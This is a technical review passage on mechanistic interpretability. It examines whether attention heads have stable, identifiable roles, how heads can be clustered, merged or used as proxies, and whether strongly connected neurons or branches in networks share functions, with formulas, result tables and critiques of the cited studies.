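Some heads do unrelated things in different contexts. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also help with acronyms and with comparing numbers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head disrupts several functions at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not what it does. It helps to test the head on several tasks and to limit claims about its function to particular inputs.

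One reason tasks share heads is that a model has too few of them. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained small attention models to solve several regression tasks at once. With at least two heads per task, each task got its own pair. With three heads for two tasks, all three contributed to both, and one had a negative sign for the first task and a positive sign for the second.

The opposite problem is a function spread over several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M. Each replacement had about 6,000 narrow heads instead of the original 12. Only 64 were active per token, and each narrow head could write in only one direction. They calculated how many original heads it took to account for 90 percent of each narrow head's output.

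About half of the narrow heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (In the paper's main text, the share spread over several heads is about 25 percent, but this breakdown implies about half.) One narrow head that continued repeated phrases with "you" came almost equally from heads 0 and 7 of layer 5. The method may cause some of this spreading, because the replacement layers only approximate the originals and are trained in a way that favours narrow functions.

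Induction itself was much more concentrated. He and colleagues measured how much each of Pythia-160M's 144 heads contributed to it. Head 0 of layer 5 scored 4.00, and the next highest head scored 0.89. Two heads worked against induction, with scores below −1.

Heads can also depend on each other in ways that ablating one head at a time does not reveal. In the small models of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), heads put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token. Sharpening one head's attention often made the model worse when the other heads were active. If a role belongs to a group of heads, one should remove and describe the group together.

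### Backup heads and unsuitable tests

Heads, like neurons, can have backups. When Lin and colleagues masked five or more active retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the fixed top 20 started retrieving in their place, though accuracy still fell. Holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed during the ablation, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) did, stops them from redirecting their attention, so the result is closer to the ablated head's own contribution.

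The choice of measure can also mislead. In that study, removing most other kinds of head seemed to increase in-context learning, because the score was the difference between the losses at two token positions. For example, if the loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, the score is 0.4. If an ablation raises the losses to 4.5 and 3.9, the score rises to 0.6 even though the predictions at both positions are worse.

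A head's role can also depend on the test prompts. Some heads in the same study matched repeated text in real documents but scored unusually low on random sequences that lacked the usual start-of-text token. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) criticises the standard retrieval test for detecting only literal copying. The test can miss heads that find a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase, and the heads it finds often don't have the same role in other domains.

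### Whether roles recur across training runs

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 versions of small GPT-style models, each from up to 50 random starts. To measure a head's stability, they found the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run and averaged the similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts lowered stability further. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no change in perplexity.

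Part of the difference between layers may come from how the heads were matched. Heads in early and late layers were also more similar to the other heads in their own layer, so almost any of them would have a good match in another run. Comparing each best match's similarity with that of random heads from the same layer would correct for this. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured the stream with CKA, which ignores rotations, so the two scores aren't on the same scale.

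Attention heads with the same role can form in different positions across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) followed previous-token heads through several training runs of the Pythia models. The heads appeared at similar times in every run, but their positions varied. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. Matching heads only within the same layer would miss some of these heads' counterparts, although Bali and colleagues found a similar overall pattern when they allowed matches from any layer.

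### What to check before accepting a head's role

1. The claim names an effect and the inputs on which it occurs. "Raises the score of the token that came next last time" is testable, while "does in-context learning" is too broad.
2. The attention score is well above chance and above that of a simple positional rule, on natural text as well as artificial sequences.
3. What the head writes fits the role.
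4. Removing the head, on inputs that played no part in choosing it, does more harm than removing random heads from the same layers. The comparison uses several random draws.
5. The harm is much greater on the named task than on others.
6. The effect remains after excluding heads that also score highly for a competing role.
7. If removing the head does little, someone has also removed its likely backups before calling it unimportant.
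8. A claim about an architecture, as opposed to one trained model, rests on several training runs and allows the role to appear in a different head or layer.

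## Attention heads: grouping them by role, layer or position

One can group attention heads by layer, by stored position within a layer, or by role. The weight file gives each head's layer and position, but finding its role takes experiments, so it would save a lot of work if layer or position predicted role.

### How to cluster heads

To cluster heads, one first measures how different each pair is. The choice of measure largely decides which heads will look alike.

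| What one compares | Two heads are alike if | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | They attend to the same tokens | What they copy from those tokens |
| Outputs | They write similar vectors | Whether later layers use them |
| Weights | Their query-key and value-output products are similar | Which parts of the weights real text uses |
| Ablation profiles | Removing them harms the same tasks | Roles that backup heads can take over |
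| Training trajectories | They develop alike during training | Different functions that develop at the same time |

For attention patterns, a common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $p$ and $q$ be the attention that two heads pay from the same token, and let $m = (p+q)/2$. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two heads' attention patterns is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if the heads attend to no token in common. Over two tokens, the patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a divergence of 0.01, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a divergence of 0.53.

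The next choice is the clustering method. Hierarchical clustering starts with each head in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. K-means represents each head as a list of numbers and groups the heads around $k$ centres, so one has to choose $k$ beforehand. Researchers often use the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. If a head's average distance is $a$ to the other heads in its cluster and $b$ to the heads in the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. For example, a head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6. The preferred number of clusters is the one with the highest average score across heads.

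The last step is to compare the clusters with known roles. These roles should be identified from different evidence than the clusters, because clustering heads by their attention patterns, for example, will pick out previous-token heads almost by definition. A suitable null comparison shuffles the role labels among the heads within each layer.

### Heads in the same layer

An early result favoured grouping by layer. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) summed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of BERT's 144 heads over many tokens. They then plotted the heads in two dimensions so that the distance between two points approximated the divergence between those heads. Heads from the same layer often lay fairly close together. Clark and colleagues did not quantify this, and a two-dimensional plot has to distort some of the distances.

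Much of the closeness may come from a single token. BERT's input has a separator after each passage, and in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention goes to it. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs with 87 percent accuracy, but from words other than nouns it mostly attends to the separator. Another head in the same layer attends from words like "the" to their noun with 94 percent accuracy.

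Suppose two such heads attend to the separator from the same 80 percent of tokens, and to entirely different words from the other 20 percent. Their average divergence is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they look alike even though their roles don't overlap. A simple way to check for this would be to leave out the separator and rescale the remaining attention. Clark and colleagues also suggest that BERT's heads may be partly redundant because its training randomly dropped some attention weights.

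Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, measured which heads a model needs instead of where they attend. They hid a fact, such as a number, in a long text and asked Qwen3-1.7B for it. A second version of the text, $x'$, had a different answer. They then ran the model on the original text $x$ but replaced one head's output with its output on $x'$. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the altered one, the head's importance is

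$$\frac{m(x) - m(x;\,\text{head from } x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

If the preference is 5 on the original text, −5 on the altered text and 4.5 with the head replaced, the head's importance is 0.05. Tan and colleagues held the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that other heads could not compensate. They also counted heads that matter because they feed information to other important heads.

Of the model's 448 heads, 29 had an average importance of at least 0.01 and were classed as critical for long contexts. Another 407 were below 0.005 and were classed as replaceable. Ten of the 28 layers contained both kinds. Replacing the outputs of the highest-ranked heads together, about 1 percent of all heads, was enough to make retrieval collapse, while replacing the same number of random heads had little effect at first.

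Tan and colleagues describe the critical heads as scattered across layers, but the nine layers they list as containing both critical and replaceable heads are the last nine in the model. Depth therefore narrows the search considerably, though it can't be used to distinguish critical heads from replaceable ones in the same layer.

They also compared head outputs by cosine similarity and found at least one nearly perpendicular pair in most layers. This is weaker evidence of diversity, because a layer with 16 heads has 120 pairs, and most of the other pairs could still be similar. The paper also defines a head's output as the vector before the output matrix. If the comparison used those vectors, the angles depend partly on each head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

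The BERT and Qwen3 results would be compatible even if they came from the same model. Two heads can attend to the same token but write different things, as induction heads and copy-suppression heads do. Two heads can also write similar things when only one of them affects the answer. Heads in the same layer can be more alike on average than heads in different layers, even if some pairs within the layer have little in common.

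### Clusters from the course of training

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, clustered heads by how they developed. Their model had two attention layers of eight heads and no feed-forward layers. At checkpoints throughout training, they made small random changes to one head's weights and measured how much the loss rose:

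$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the current weights, $w$ for the changed ones and $\ell$ for the loss. The team set the constant $n\beta$ to 30. When the formula gives a low value, many nearby weights work about as well as the current ones, which suggests a simple function. Computing the value for each head over training gives one curve per head. The team joined each head's curve for general text to its curve for computer code, then clustered the joined curves one layer at a time.

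In layer 1, all four clustering methods separated the two induction heads from the other six. A randomly chosen pair of heads would have a 1 in 28 chance of being the induction heads. In layer 0, the clusters matched the heads' roles less closely. With two clusters, an unusual head that memorises common token sequences was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads.

With only eight curves per layer, the silhouette score and two similar measures were little help in choosing the number of clusters, so the team chose it by eye. Someone who already knows the heads' roles could easily favour a number that fits them. Three more training runs provide better evidence, because clusters fitted to the original run mostly matched the same roles in the new ones. There were a few errors, such as a previous-token head that landed in the current-token cluster.

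The table shows where the roles appeared, counting heads from 0.

| Run | Previous-token heads (layer 0) | Current-token head (layer 0) | Induction heads (layer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The two induction heads are adjacent in the first run but not in the fourth. Two heads chosen at random from eight would be adjacent a quarter of the time, so the first run alone is weak evidence that induction heads form next to each other.

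Heads in different layers can also share a role. In the original run, one head in each layer specialised in matching brackets, and the later one relied on heads in layer 0 when brackets were nested. Clustering each layer separately can't group the two bracket heads together.

### Merging heads as a test of stored position

When developers convert a trained model to grouped-query attention, they must choose which heads will share keys and values. They usually group heads that are stored next to each other. If merging similar heads harms the model less, comparing this grouping with one based on similarity tests whether adjacent heads are unusually alike.

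In *Optimised Grouped-Query Attention Mechanism for Transformers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a large difference for LLaMA-2-7B between grouping adjacent heads and using a search to group heads with similar activity. They merged the heads in each group by averaging their key and value weights, then fine-tuned the model. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Before merging, the model scored 39.8 on MMLU and 90.1 on QNLI.

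| Average group size | MMLU, adjacent heads | MMLU, search | QNLI, adjacent heads | QNLI, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.5 | 39.3 | 83.7 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 38.3 | 80.5 | 88.6 |
| 4 | 29.0 | 36.5 | 74.6 | 86.5 |
| 6 | 26.4 | 33.8 | 73.2 | 85.0 |

However, the search could also make groups of unequal size, and it measured each grouping's accuracy and returned the best. When Chen and colleagues compared it with a brute-force search on the much smaller OPT-125M, using equal-sized groups for both, guidance from the heads' activity added only about 0.3 points on average. Most of the gain in the table may therefore come from trying several groupings and keeping the best, or from the unequal sizes.

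Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, got a different result because they aligned the heads' internal coordinates first. Suppose two heads store the same information about a token, one as the value (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than either and matches neither head's output matrix. If the second head's channels are rotated by a quarter turn, and its output matrix is adjusted to compensate, both values become (1, 0) and averaging them loses nothing. For each pair of heads, Jin and colleagues found the rotation $Q$ that minimises $\|QX - Y\|^2$, where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two heads' keys or values on the same text. For keys, rotary position encoding limits $Q$ to rotations within each pair of channels.

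The keys and values of most pairs of heads in LLaMA2-7B were almost perpendicular before alignment and much more similar afterwards. This increase shows that the original angles meant little. It doesn't show that the heads had similar functions, because fitting a rotation makes any two sets of vectors look more alike.

The table gives average accuracy on eight question-answering and common-sense benchmarks after further training. The aligned versions are those that minimised the distance between heads.

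| Model | Key-value heads | Not aligned | Aligned, adjacent heads | Aligned, grouped by keys | Aligned, grouped by values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 → 16 | 84.60 | 86.16 | 85.68 | 86.35 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 → 8 | 81.65 | 84.54 | 83.94 | 84.42 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 → 4 | 77.03 | 81.77 | 80.37 | 82.36 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 16 → 8 | 64.99 | 68.54 | 65.99 | 68.53 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 16 → 4 | 59.55 | 65.33 | 65.32 | 65.66 |

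Aligning adjacent heads raised the score by 1.6 to 5.8 points. After alignment, grouping heads by values instead of position changed the score by −0.1 to +0.6 points, and grouping by keys never helped. When Jin and colleagues aligned heads by angle instead of distance, the results of regrouping were again mixed, and grouping by values once scored 3.7 points lower than grouping adjacent heads.

The near-tie probably arises because it matters little which heads share once they are aligned and retrained. It is not evidence that adjacent heads are alike, because LLaMA2-7B has separate keys and values for every head, so an adjacent group is effectively a random one. Neither paper reports scores for random groups, which would settle this directly. If adjacent and random groups did equally well, stored position would have no value for merging.

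### When adjacent heads become real neighbours

The situation changes once a model trains with shared keys and values. Each query head in a group now contributes to the same key matrix, whose gradient is the sum of their separate contributions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{group}} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K}\right|_{\text{through head } i}$$

Training fits the keys to all the heads in the group, and fits each head's queries to those keys. Sharing values further limits how much the heads can differ. If two tokens have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), a head that attends to them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 collects (0.9, 0.1), and one with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 collects (0.2, 0.8). Two heads with the same attention pattern collect the same vector, so only their output matrices can make their outputs differ. With separate values, they could collect unrelated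 information from the same tokens.

This gives the heads in a group a real connection but no order. Heads that share keys can still do different jobs, because each has its own queries and output matrix. The same applies to converted models, where further training adapts the grouped heads to each other, whichever ones the developer put together.

### How many heads can stand in for the rest

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because each token is compared with every earlier one. Sparse attention reduces this computation by first estimating which blocks of text matter and skipping the others. In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few heads could make this estimate for all the heads.

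One study took the 1,024 tokens that received the most attention from one head of Llama-3.1-8B in a text of 8,000 tokens, and added up how much attention other heads gave to the same tokens. The overlap was very high in every layer except the first. Heads differed mainly in how narrowly they focused. The study's method therefore averages the queries and keys of several heads into a proxy head, ranks the blocks by the proxy's attention, and sets the number of top blocks to read separately for each real head.

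One proxy per layer was enough for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the team used four, which is also the number of key-value heads in each of its layers. The table shows average scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks with texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Proxy heads | Full attention | 61–69% skipped | 74–80% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 89.46 | 90.18 | 89.42 |
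| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 87.92 | 87.30 | 87.04 |

The heads are thus highly redundant for choosing which parts of a text to attend to. This doesn't make 31 of Llama's 32 heads dispensable, because each head still computes its own attention within the chosen blocks and produces its own output. Each also attends to at least 2,048 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for heads to differ. The model also used full attention while generating its answer. Part of the overlap could come from a few tokens that most heads attend to, such as the separator in BERT, so the measurement is worth repeating without them.

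### Choosing a grouping

Tan and colleagues compared several groupings of heads when they built more efficient versions of Qwen3-1.7B. They kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads and used linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, in the rest. After retraining, they measured how often each version found a single hidden item.

| Heads that kept ordinary attention | 16,000–32,000 tokens | 64,000–256,000 tokens |
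|---|---|---|
| The same stored positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random heads in every layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Random heads from the whole network | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| The most important heads in every layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| The most important heads in the whole network | 98.7% | 81.7% |

Choosing heads by stored position did about as well as choosing at random within each layer, as expected if position is uninformative. The importance scores helped most when they also determined how many heads each layer kept. On the longest texts, choosing the most important heads within each layer was no better than choosing at random.

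This complicates Tan and colleagues' case for choosing by head instead of by layer, because much of the benefit on long texts may come from giving late layers more ordinary attention. Testing a version with as many ordinary-attention heads in each layer as the best one, but chosen at random within the layer, would show how much. Choosing heads at random across the whole network did badly, which they attribute partly to layers left with no ordinary attention. But a random quarter of the heads leaves any given layer without ordinary attention only about 1 percent of the time, so an unlucky draw is at least as plausible an explanation. Such layers did matter when they kept ordinary attention in only one head in eight and chose strictly by importance, since requiring at least one ordinary-attention head per layer then raised accuracy on the longest texts from 58.1 to 81.0 percent.

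Elaborate groupings of heads should be compared with simple controls. Zhao (2026), in *Asymmetric Attention Heads*, clustered heads by statistics of their activity and limited how far back each cluster could attend. Several versions predicted text better than full attention in a single training run, but fixed limits could do about as well as the adaptive clusters.

The best way to group attention heads depends on the purpose. To find the heads a task needs, one should measure each head's effect and use depth only to narrow the search. To estimate which parts of a long text matter, one can treat all the heads in a layer, or those that share keys, as a single unit. When merging heads, aligning them matters more than choosing which ones to combine. A head's stored position is useful only where it indicates something else, such as which heads share keys and values.

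## Weight-graph distance: whether strongly connected neurons share a function

Reordering a layer changes a neuron's row number but not which neurons it connects to, or how strongly. One could find a network's functional parts from its weights, without running it on any data, if its neurons form strongly connected clusters and the neurons in each cluster share a function. There is fairly good evidence for clusters in some networks, but much weaker evidence for shared function.

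### From weights to clusters

Filan and colleagues turn a plain network into a graph with one point per neuron. The link between two neurons in adjacent layers is as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them, so the weight's sign doesn't matter. In convolutional networks, the points are channels, and a link's strength is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that connects two channels. Neurons in the same layer have no direct link, so they count as close only if they connect to the same neurons in the layers around them.

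Take two layers of two units, U1 and U2 followed by V1 and V2. The weights U1–V1 and U2–V2 are 1, and the weights U1–V2 and U2–V1 are 0.1. The obvious way to divide these units is into the pairs U1, V1 and U2, V2. The normalised cut measures how good a division is. For groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ it is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{cut}(X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $\mathrm{cut}(X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave the group, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the link strengths of all its units, so that links inside the group count twice.

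| Division | Strength leaving each group | Total for each group | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1, V1 and U2, V2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| U1, V2 and U2, V1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.82 |
| U1, U2 and V1, V2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.00 |

Dividing the normalised cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group. This share is 9 percent for the matching division and 91 percent for the crossed one.

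With hundreds of neurons there are too many divisions to try them all, and finding the best one is NP-hard, but spectral clustering can find a good one. Let $A$ be the matrix of link strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The method computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1}A$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each neuron $k$ coordinates, then groups the neurons by k-means. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same coordinate. The next is 0.18, and its eigenvector gives U1 and V1 the coordinate 1 and U2 and V2 the coordinate −1, so grouping by these coordinates produces the matching division.

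### Reordering and rescaling

Reordering the units doesn't change any cut, but rescaling them can. Suppose U1 is a ReLU unit that receives its input from an earlier layer outside the graph. Multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's function, but it reduces U1's links to V1 and V2 to 0.1 and 0.01. V1 is then linked as strongly to U2 as to U1, and the normalised cut of the matching division rises from 0.18 to 0.41.

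The usual remedy is to bring every hidden unit to the same scale before building the graph. Filan and colleagues multiply each unit's incoming weights and bias by a factor that makes their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) equal to $\sqrt{2}$, then divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. They work through the layers in order, because changing one layer's outgoing weights changes the next layer's incoming ones. All rescaled copies of a network then give the same graph.

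They describe this step for networks that they train to be clusterable, since training could otherwise lower the cut just by rescaling units. Their measurements of ordinary networks use the weights as trained, so arbitrary scales may have affected those results. The choice of $\sqrt{2}$ on the incoming side is also a convention, and fixing the outgoing weights instead would give a different graph. Some data would make it possible to avoid this choice by measuring how much of a neuron's input variation comes from each sender, which rescaling doesn't affect.

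### Clusterability compared with shuffled networks

Filan and colleagues trained plain networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on images of digits or clothing, and pruned 90 percent of the weights. They compared each network's cut with those of 50 shuffled copies. They also tested convolutional networks, including published ImageNet classifiers, for which they used 100 shuffles.

The table gives the average share of link strength that leaves a cluster when the neurons are divided into 12 clusters. If link strength were unrelated to the clusters, the share would be about 92 percent.

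| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Networks with a lower cut than every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, digits, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, digits, dropout, pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, digits, L1 penalty, pruned | 83.9% | 22.7% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, dropout, pruned | 85.6% | 83.9% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 67.8% | 30.0% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |
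| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1 of 1 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% | 0 of 1 (lower than 99 of 100) |

Many of these differences are reliable, but most are small. Even in the plain networks with dropout, about 70 percent of a cluster's link strength goes to other clusters. Inception-V3 has a low cut mainly because its designers built it from separate branches, and its shuffled versions keep that design. None of the small convolutional networks was more clusterable than its shuffled versions after pruning, under any of the training methods tested.

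Shuffling the weights of networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, made them far more clusterable, probably because it scattered a few large weights into fragments that are easy to separate. A comparison with shuffled weights can therefore fail badly when a network has a few very strong links.

To find out where clusterability comes from, the team trained networks on random images with random labels. When the networks could not learn the labels, none of the 20 was more clusterable than all its shuffles. When the task was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than all their shuffles, to about the same degree as networks trained on real pictures. So clusters seem to form when a network learns something. But random labels have no natural subtasks, so clusters can form even when there is no meaningful division of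 labour to reflect.

Two other experiments had mixed results. In one, each image contained two digits side by side, and the label was either the class they shared or the last digit of their sum. Adding two different digits should favour processing the halves separately, and networks trained on sums had cuts further below those of their shuffled versions (by 0.72, compared with 0.11 for shared classes). With clothing in place of digits, the differences were much closer, at 0.41 for sums and 0.35 for shared classes. In the other, Filan and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, expecting a different region of the network to specialise in each. These networks were no more clusterable than networks trained on lines alone.

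Clusters are also easy to create on purpose. Before training, the team gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag, and weakened the others. In pruned digit classifiers, this lowered the share of connection strength leaving a cluster from 74 to 48 percent, while test accuracy stayed at about 98 percent. Since the tags were random, a low share can come from the starting weights and need not reflect anything about the task.

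### Whether removing a cluster does more damage

To test what the clusters do, Hod and colleagues switched off a cluster's neurons in one layer at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off matched random groups of neurons.

Each part is ranked by damage against its 19 random groups, and its rank is converted to a fraction $p$ that is lower when the part does more damage. The ranking score is the average of $-\log p$. A part that does more damage than all 19 groups contributes about 3.7, and the average would be 0.98 if clusters were no different from random groups. The typical effect is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the damage from a part and $\mu$ is the mean damage from its random groups. A value of 1.2 corresponds to a part doing about 50 percent more damage than its random groups do on average.

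The table shows results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. The last column instead applies the ranking score to the gap between the classes that lose the most and the least accuracy.

| Network | Ranking score, damage | Typical effect, damage | Ranking score, gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
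| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

An unusual number of clusters were highly important, but in three of the five networks the typical cluster was not. The values below 1 make the clusters look less important than they were, because the formula limits how much a very damaging group can raise the average. Even random groups would average somewhat less than 1. For example, if half the groups did no damage and the other half did twice the mean damage, the average would be 0.67.

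Removing a cluster could also do more damage than removing a random group because each neuron in the cluster matters more, not because the neurons share a function. The random groups matched the clusters in size and layer but not in link strength, and clustering may gather strongly connected neurons. Comparing the clusters with random groups of the same total link strength would rule out this explanation.

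The gap in lost accuracy between classes is a closer test of shared function, because removing a group that handles a particular kind of object should harm some classes much more than others. Clusters did no better than random groups on this test in almost all conditions. They could still share a function that many classes need, such as detecting fur. Hod and colleagues looked for such functions by generating the image that most excites a whole group of neurons. In the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, these images excited weight-based clusters reliably but only slightly more than random groups, by roughly 10 percent.

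Clusters based on correlated activity had no clear overall advantage over clusters based on weights. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to work from the weights alone, but it could also mean that neither method finds the network's real functional parts.

### Branch specialisation

A branch is the extreme case of a cluster, since no weights connect it to the branches beside it. AlexNet's designers split its first layer into two branches so that the network would fit on two graphics processors. Black-and-white edge detectors formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other, and the same division appears each time researchers retrain the network. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, also found it in other networks with split early layers and when training on a different set of photographs.

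Their most striking results are from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose layers have four branches of unequal size. In one layer, all 9 units that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. In the next layer, all 30 units related to curves are in a branch with 96 of 480. If units were assigned to branches at random, the probabilities of these groupings would be below 1 in $10^8$ and 1 in $10^{20}$, respectively.

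Voss and colleagues suggest that this happens through feedback during training. Early units in a branch are useful only to later units in the same branch, so they learn features that those later units need, while the later units learn to use what the early ones provide. This feedback can make a small initial difference between branches grow.

Filter size is a confound, however. The branches in both examples use 5 × 5 filters, while their neighbours use 3 × 3 or 1 × 1 filters, and some features may need a larger filter. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain similar features, so filter size alone would have put curves in the first layer's 5 × 5 branch and colour in the second's. This is a good argument that filter size isn't the whole explanation, but it could still contribute. AlexNet is cleaner evidence because its two branches have filters of the same size.

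Later work on InceptionV1 makes filter size look more important. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five later layers with a method that breaks a layer's activity into simpler features. Animal features tended to be in the 5 × 5 branches of several successive layers, and colour features in a 1 × 1 branch. This pattern could come from filter size, or from connections between similar branches in successive layers. The specialisation was less complete than in the early layers. In one layer, the 5 × 5 branch typically carried 40 to 60 percent of an animal feature. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full count, so we can't calculate how unlikely the pattern is.

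Voss and colleagues looked for the same division in layers without branches. They computed a singular value decomposition of the absolute values of the weights between two layers, which finds the main patterns of connection between units. In the four-unit example, one pattern gives all units the same sign and reflects overall strength, while the other separates the two pairs by giving them opposite signs. In the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, the strongest pattern separated colour from black-and-white, and the next seemed to reflect how fine the detail was.

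This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by fineness of detail. When the team trained a network with four branches in its first layer, the branches differed in both respects. So branches may reinforce a division that ordinary training already produces. The evidence is mostly visual, from plots of the early layers of two versions of InceptionV1 and one specially built network. Shuffling the weights before the decomposition would show how easily such patterns arise by chance.

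### Modular structure without modular function

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks with a known structure and measured how function depended on it. Each network had two densely connected halves of 100 neurons, and each half saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). The halves therefore needed to exchange only one bit of information.

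The experimenters varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that existed. They measured structure by modularity, $Q$, the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For two equal halves,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for complete separation.

Three tests measured specialisation. The first retrained only the final weights of one half of the network, behind a bottleneck of five neurons, to see which digit that half could identify. The second searched for the 5 percent of weights most useful for identifying a digit and recorded which half they were in. The third compared a half's activity across inputs that shared one digit. Each score compares the half's own digit with the other half's.

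With $Q = 0.35$, the halves had about 18 percent of the possible connections between them and showed little or no specialisation. The retraining and activity measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, a value that leaves about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the halves in each direction. The measure based on useful weights began to rise at lower $Q$, but rose little until $Q$ was above 0.4.

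We can compare this roughly with Filan and colleagues' plain digit networks trained with dropout. About 30 percent of a cluster's link strength stayed inside it, compared with 8 percent expected by chance, so $Q$ is about 0.22, or about a quarter of its maximum of 0.92. The divided networks showed little specialisation at 70 percent of their maximum $Q$.

The comparison is not quite fair, since Béna and Goodman imposed the division before training, while Filan and colleagues' clusters mostly formed during it and might follow function more closely. Still, a network can evidently have far stronger clusters than Filan and colleagues found and yet no division of labour between them. In later experiments, reported in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation also requires an environment with separable features,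 and that it appears mostly when the network has few resources to spare. They also found that a half can be specialised at one moment and not at another.

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for communities of modules in three related language models with about 7 billion parameters. Each module is a whole weight matrix, such as the one that produces a layer's queries. They pruned each model separately for 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, recorded how much of each module survived, and had ChatGPT list the skills the questions required. They then linked modules that mattered for the same skills, and linked skills that relied on the same modules.

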